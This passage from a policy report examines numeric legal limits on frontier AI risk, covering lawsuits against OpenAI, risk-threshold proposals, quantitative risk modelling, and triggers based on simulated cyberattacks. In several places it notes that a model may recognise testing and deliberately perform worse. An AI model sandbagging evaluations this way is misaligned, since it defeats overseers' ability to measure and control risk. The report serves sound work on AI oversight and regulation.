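The state says that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. A judge can decide these claims without a risk limit by comparing what the company said with what it did. Whether OpenAI had the safeguards "necessary to adequately protect the public" is harder to decide. The phrase resembles the "adequate protection" that American nuclear law requires, but the NRC has decades of detailed regulations on what a plant must do. On the nuisance claim, California courts generally ask whether an interference with the public's rights is substantial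 and unreasonable, which means weighing the harm against the value of the activity. A judge would have few precedents for weighing the two in a case about AI testing.

OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the company also complains that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Common practice helped the British knitting companies in the Supreme Court, but they could also point to an official noise limit. OpenAI has no such limit to rely on, and the low scores for company frameworks suggest that common practice in AI is a weak standard.

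A numerical limit on how often incidents occur would not have settled the case by itself, because a court would also need to know the number of incidents and the number of tests. Eighty losses of control would be a rate of 1 in 1,000 if there were 80,000 tests, but 1 in 100,000 if there were 8 million. The state accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide full information about its incidents.

The penalties are small compared with the other remedies. California wants $2,500 per violation, so OpenAI would owe $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents once, but could owe far more if it counted every misled customer. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices in question and change how it works, and the judge would have to decide which changes are enough. In a separate suit over consumer safety, Texas wants a court-appointed expert to approve OpenAI's new models (Smalley,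 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). Neither the judge nor the expert would have a statutory risk limit to apply.

Four advocacy groups have sued five developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, over the danger of the technology itself. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) calls the companies' own estimates of the odds of disaster "intolerably high" and cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about a 25% chance that AI's future goes very badly. Amodei's figure is a personal forecast about AI as a whole, so a court could not treat it as the calculated risk of any one company's model. California law also sets no tolerable probability for a court to compare it with.

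## Designing numeric limits for AI risk

Researchers have begun to work out what a legal limit on AI risk could look like. The main obstacle is measuring the risk. Estimates of how many deaths a model might cause can easily differ by a factor of 1,000, so a limit on estimated deaths would settle few disputes about whether a model complies. A limit on something testers can observe, such as whether a model completes a simulated cyberattack, would be easier to apply, but a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

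### Advice to use risk thresholds indirectly

Much later work builds on the advice of Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). They define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, such as a cap on how much a model may raise the chance that criminals cause a certain amount of economic damage. In principle, they prefer risk thresholds to capability thresholds, because a capable model poses little risk if nobody who wants to misuse it has access. But risk is much harder to estimate than capability, so they recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level, and set its capability thresholds there. The company would rely mainly on those capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

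A company that has just finished an expensive model has a strong incentive to find its risk acceptable. Fixing the threshold in advance makes this harder, but it also gives the company a new incentive to underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest that separate assessors estimate each stage of an attack and that regulators check the results. They also think regulators have the most legitimate claim to set the threshold.

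A risk threshold needs a scope as well as a number. If it covers only harm within 12 months, it excludes harm from a biological weapon that takes years to develop. If it applies to each model separately, the total risk can grow with the number of models, just as it can grow with the number of rocket launches when a limit applies to each launch.

### Turning test scores into risk estimates

The most detailed method comes from SaferAI, the group that scored company frameworks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks a misuse risk into the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. The researchers first estimate these figures for attackers without AI, using incident reports and past cases. They then ask experts how each figure would change if attackers had a model that could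 reliably solve tasks up to a certain difficulty on a standard test. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and answer again. A computer then draws many combinations from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of possible harm.

As a check, the team secretly altered 3 of 12 probabilities before sending them to a cybersecurity specialist, who objected to all three. This suggests that reviewers can catch crude errors, though the check involved only one reviewer.

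Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing to state espionage. The results suggested that the AI of the time increased the risk in seven of the nine. Nine human experts gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. The team also had language models simulate experts so it could cover more scenarios.

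The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attempts, than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the assumed AI became more capable. The simulated experts predicted less total risk than the humans and were more confident, so a regulator that let companies use simulated experts might get lower risk estimates with narrower ranges. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

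### A worked estimate

An invented example shows how quickly the uncertainty grows. Suppose a regulator wants to know how many deaths a new model would add each year through one kind of terrorist attack:

added deaths per year = attempts per year × added chance of success × deaths per success

Each factor below has a tenfold range, which is narrow for events that almost never happen.

| | Low | Middle | High |
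|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Added chance of success | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Deaths per success | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
| **Added deaths per year** | **0.01** | **0.27** | **10** |
| Added successful attacks per year | 1 in 10,000 | 9 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

The high result is 1,000 times the low one, and limits of 0.1 or 1 added death a year fall between them. HSE's level for large industrial accidents, one in 5,000 per year, also does if the regulator compares it with the frequency of successful attacks. A limit outside the range would give a clear answer but would be hard to defend. The old Dutch guide value for 100 deaths, one in 10 million per year, would rule out almost any model with a conceivable link to an attack. A limit above ten deaths a year would allow this model even under the most pessimistic assumptions.

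The extreme results are less likely than the middle ones. If the factors are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, the total has a one in six chance of exceeding one death a year. The median is about 0.3 deaths and the average about 0.6, so a model would meet a limit of 0.5 if judged by the median but not if judged by the average. The factors may also rise together, since a model that makes attacks more likely to succeed may attract more attackers. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not capture this link. If all three factors moved in step, the chance of exceeding one death would double to one in three. A law would have to specify which statistic to compare with the limit and how to account for links between the factors.

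A developer could also lower the total without making any single assumption look unreasonable. Halving each factor would cut the result to an eighth.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports similar worries from a workshop of 22 experts. Nobody can check these models against outcomes, because the catastrophes they describe have not happened. Some conclusions change when an analyst varies the inputs within plausible ranges. Many models cover only a few scenarios, so they give a lower bound on the total risk, but a safety limit requires an upper bound. These criticisms are more credible because several co-authors build such models themselves. Jackson, Raman and colleagues see more promise in using the models to compare safeguards, because two models can give different estimates of total damage and still show that the same safeguard helps most. The expert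 teams that studied the ammonia plant similarly agreed more on the ranking of its hazards than on the size of the risk.

### A trigger that testers can observe

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) looked for minimum thresholds that all developers could share, and reached a different result for each of three dangers.

| Danger | Proposed trigger for stronger safeguards | Can anyone apply it now? |
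|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The model completes a 32-step simulated attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Expert estimates show that AI clearly raises the chance of success at the stages that hold attackers back | No, because those estimates do not exist |
| AI that speeds up AI research | AI progress is at least five times faster than its earlier trend for at least three months | Yes, using test scores |

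No model had completed the simulated cyberattack before 2026. In April of that year, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, which completed it in 6 of 10. OpenAI's policy required extra safeguards at that level, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold and so required none for the more capable model. A threshold shared by both companies would have applied to both models.

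Anterola and colleagues also estimated that, under their assumptions, open access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in cybercrime losses. They compare this with the $1 billion in California's definition of catastrophic risk, though that figure applies to a single incident and most of the $68 billion comes from small crimes. The result also depends on an estimate of worldwide cybercrime that ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If the team had overestimated attempts, success and damage about fourfold each, the total would fall to $1 billion. The trigger would stand even if the dollar figure were wrong, because it is based on the change from no completed attacks to some.

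They found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to set a numerical trigger. Breach reports and simulated attacks provide some data on cybercrime, but nobody can observe any of the three factors for biological attacks. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that their frequency is effectively zero, nobody has seen a whole attack succeed, and the death toll is hypothetical. The available tests also focus on knowledge, where models already score highly, but an attacker's main barriers are probably physical and practical.

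The closest evidence on the whole process comes from Anthropic's trials of how much its models help people with the task. Scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, which was just below the company's warning level of 2. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small, and a model that recognised it was being tested might have deliberately helped less. Whether a model exceeded a legal limit of 2 could therefore have depended on chance.

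The cyber trigger is clearer, but it also depends on the method. The team states it as a confidence interval so that one lucky run does not decide the result. However, with the interval they chose, a single success puts the lower end above zero and sets off the trigger. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would have a 40% chance of setting it off in 10 runs and a 92% chance in 50, so a law would have to fix the number of runs.

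### Certifying a failure rate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes an approach borrowed from aircraft certification. A public authority would set the acceptable failure rate and the conditions it covers, and a developer would then use a prescribed statistical test to show that its system complies. The test makes small random changes to an input, such as adding glare to a camera image, and estimates how often they cause a wrong answer, without needing access to the system's internals. This would separate the political question of how much failure to accept from the technical question of whether a system meets the standard.

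They illustrate the idea with a car's emergency braking system and the aviation figure of one in a billion per hour, though they did not certify a real system. Their method is unlikely to reach that figure. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula for how far a sample average may be from the true average. At 99% confidence, the formula gives the number of test images needed for a margin of one in a billion:

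ln(100) ÷ (2 × 0.000000001²) = about 2.3 billion billion

A margin of one in 1,000 needs about 2.3 million images, which is far more realistic.

The approach fits general-purpose AI less well. The statistical guarantee assumes that the system's confidence scores follow a normal distribution, but language models' scores often do not. Levy and Perl also exclude malicious users and conditions outside the agreed range, so a certificate would provide little information about the risk of a deliberate attack.

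### A binding probability limit with a prescribed calculation

The closest precedent for this design is the Dutch limit on individual risk. A law could forbid the release of any model whose expected additional deaths, calculated by an official method, exceed one a year. A public institute could set the method's assumptions about attackers. A court would check whether the developer had followed the method and met the limit. It would seldom have to decide whether the assumptions were true, although a developer might challenge them when the government adopted them.

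The limit would probably start to erode through those assumptions. A model with a calculated toll of three deaths a year would fail, but if the institute cut the assumed number of attempts from ten to three, the calculated toll would drop to 0.9 and the model would pass.

The calculation could also go out of date within months. Leading models scored about 20% in early 2025 on Cybench, one of the two tests in the SaferAI cyber study. By July 2026 the top score was about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues rejected the test because it no longer distinguished between strong models. The Dutch software fell behind its international version even though chemical tanks change slowly.

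The comparison with chemical plants also fails in a more basic way. Dutch analysts could draw on records of leaks and ruptures, though these were patchy, and leaking tanks do not change tactics when defences improve, as attackers do. Jackson and colleagues point out that most AI risk models describe a single fixed situation. A prescribed method for AI would also serve far fewer cases than the Dutch one, and a single SaferAI risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

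### A binding limit on something observable

In radiation law, estimates of cancer risk help explain where the dose limits are set, but an inspector only has to measure the dose. An AI law could similarly forbid open access to any model that completes a specified simulated cyberattack, unless independent testers find that its safeguards block at least 99% of attempts at misuse. The regulator would publish the risk estimate behind the 99% threshold, but nobody would have to recalculate it for each model.

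That estimate would still be uncertain. The calculation by Anterola and colleagues implies that safeguards would have to cut misuse to about 1.5% of its level under open access, and the figure runs from about 0.7% to 7% across their range for worldwide cybercrime. The advantage is that people would argue about the estimate once, when the regulator set the limit. A court could review whether the published reasons supported the number, and in later cases it would mainly have to establish what the tests found. Publishing the reasons also makes later changes easier to judge, as with ONR's proposed radiation figures.

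A regulator could weaken this kind of limit by changing the test conditions, such as by allowing fewer runs, choosing an easier network or giving the model less computing power. In the simulated attack, a tenfold increase in the computing budget improved results by up to 59%.

Unlike a radiation reading, a model's test score might be misleading because the model recognises that it is being tested and deliberately does badly. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. A high score is more reliable because a model cannot complete an attack that is beyond its ability. This makes the test better suited to triggering safeguards than to proving that none are necessary. Even then, the regulator would need access to company records to check the safeguards, and Anterola and colleagues found no body with the power to enforce a shared threshold in this way.

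### A presumptive limit with a duty to give reasons

The main precedent for a presumptive limit is the EPA's cancer-risk figure of one in 10,000. For AI, a regulator could presume that a model is unacceptable if it is estimated to cause more than one death a year, but still allow its release if the regulator explains why. For example, the regulator might find that the estimate rests on one implausible assumption, or that the model would help defenders more than attackers. Koessler and colleagues suggest a similar procedure, in which a company that crosses a threshold must notify its board or a regulator, which could then have the power to veto the release.

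A court could review the regulator's explanation without choosing between competing risk models, much as the Dutch court did when it found Amsterdam's reasons inadequate. It could check whether the regulator had considered the high estimates as well as the low ones and had treated similar developers alike.

Exceptions could become routine. A regulator that once accepted "a competitor's model is already just as dangerous" as a reason would find it hard to refuse the next developer who offered it. If every decision repeated the same reasons, the limit would do little to constrain developers, even though the regulator had followed the procedure each time.

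AI regulation may lack two features of the older regimes, outsiders who can challenge a risk estimate and time to reconsider a decision. Amsterdam's opponent was a chemical company with its own risk consultants, whereas outsiders rarely have the information to challenge an AI developer's estimate. Some of that information could help an attacker, so a regulator could not publish all of it. Jackson and colleagues propose giving trusted technical bodies more detail than the public, and a court would need similar access. The Dutch court could give a minister a year to reconsider gas extraction, but a ruling made a year after a developer published a model's weights (the files needed to run it) would come too late, because nobody can reliably recall them.

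### A guidance value only

Non-binding numeric guidance, such as HSE's tolerability levels and the NRC's safety goals, is the design closest to what Koessler and colleagues recommend for now. A regulator would publish a tolerable level of risk and ask developers to explain how their capability thresholds relate to it. The regulator could revise the figure quickly when better evidence appeared. Companies would also have less reason to distort their risk estimates, because a high estimate would not automatically block a release.

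Developers could ignore the number, and outsiders might never find out. Developers could also treat any estimate below it as proof that they had done enough. Like the NRC's goals, the number could make new safety requirements harder to justify, even while the risk estimates are still poor.

A court would apply whatever legal duty lay behind the guidance, as British courts do. The EU's duty to mitigate systemic risk could be such a duty, but AI developers, unlike most British employers, have little established good practice against which a court could compare their conduct. California mainly requires a developer to follow its own framework, so a developer could probably disregard the official number by leaving it out of that framework. A developer that met the number might also cite it in its defence after an accident, as the British knitting companies did with the noise code.

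### The case for binding numbers now

Companies already decide how much risk the public will bear each time they release a model. They rarely quantify that risk, and they make the decision under commercial pressure. A legal limit would make the accepted level of risk public and apply the same limit to every developer. It would also address Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause.

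Waiting for reliable accident data could also defeat the purpose of a limit, because the data would consist of the disasters the limit is supposed to prevent. Aviation regulators adopted their one-in-a-billion figure without waiting for certainty, but they had an accident record and strict engineering rules to support it, and AI has neither. A limit on completed cyberattacks, however, would not require anyone to estimate a tiny probability.

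### The case for waiting

Setting a limit too early could make risk estimates less accurate. Regulators currently need developers to be candid about how severe the harm could be, but a developer that knows a high estimate will block its product has a strong incentive to produce a lower one. Government experts would struggle to prove that estimate wrong, since even independent experts disagree widely. Regulators might then assure the public that the product is safe based on little more than the developer's preferred assumptions.

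A limit could also stop useful models. The $68 billion estimate includes harm from attackers but not the harm prevented by defenders who use the same AI to find and fix weaknesses. About 73% of the estimated harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, where Anterola and colleagues think defensive AI is most mature. If defenders prevented all the harm from these crimes, about $18 billion would remain, and the paper's conclusion about open access would still hold. Counting defenders might change the conclusion in a case where the estimated harm was closer to the limit.

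These objections are much stronger against a limit on calculated deaths than against a limit on an observed ability. They also depend on the estimates improving in the meantime. Koessler and colleagues urged companies and regulators in 2024 to collect data on near misses and small-scale harm, yet two years later the biological estimates that a limit would need still did not exist. A research consortium led by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI is working on them. Jackson and colleagues recommend legal protection for developers that report risks in good faith. Participants in their workshop wanted an independent body to collect the reports, as NASA does for aviation.
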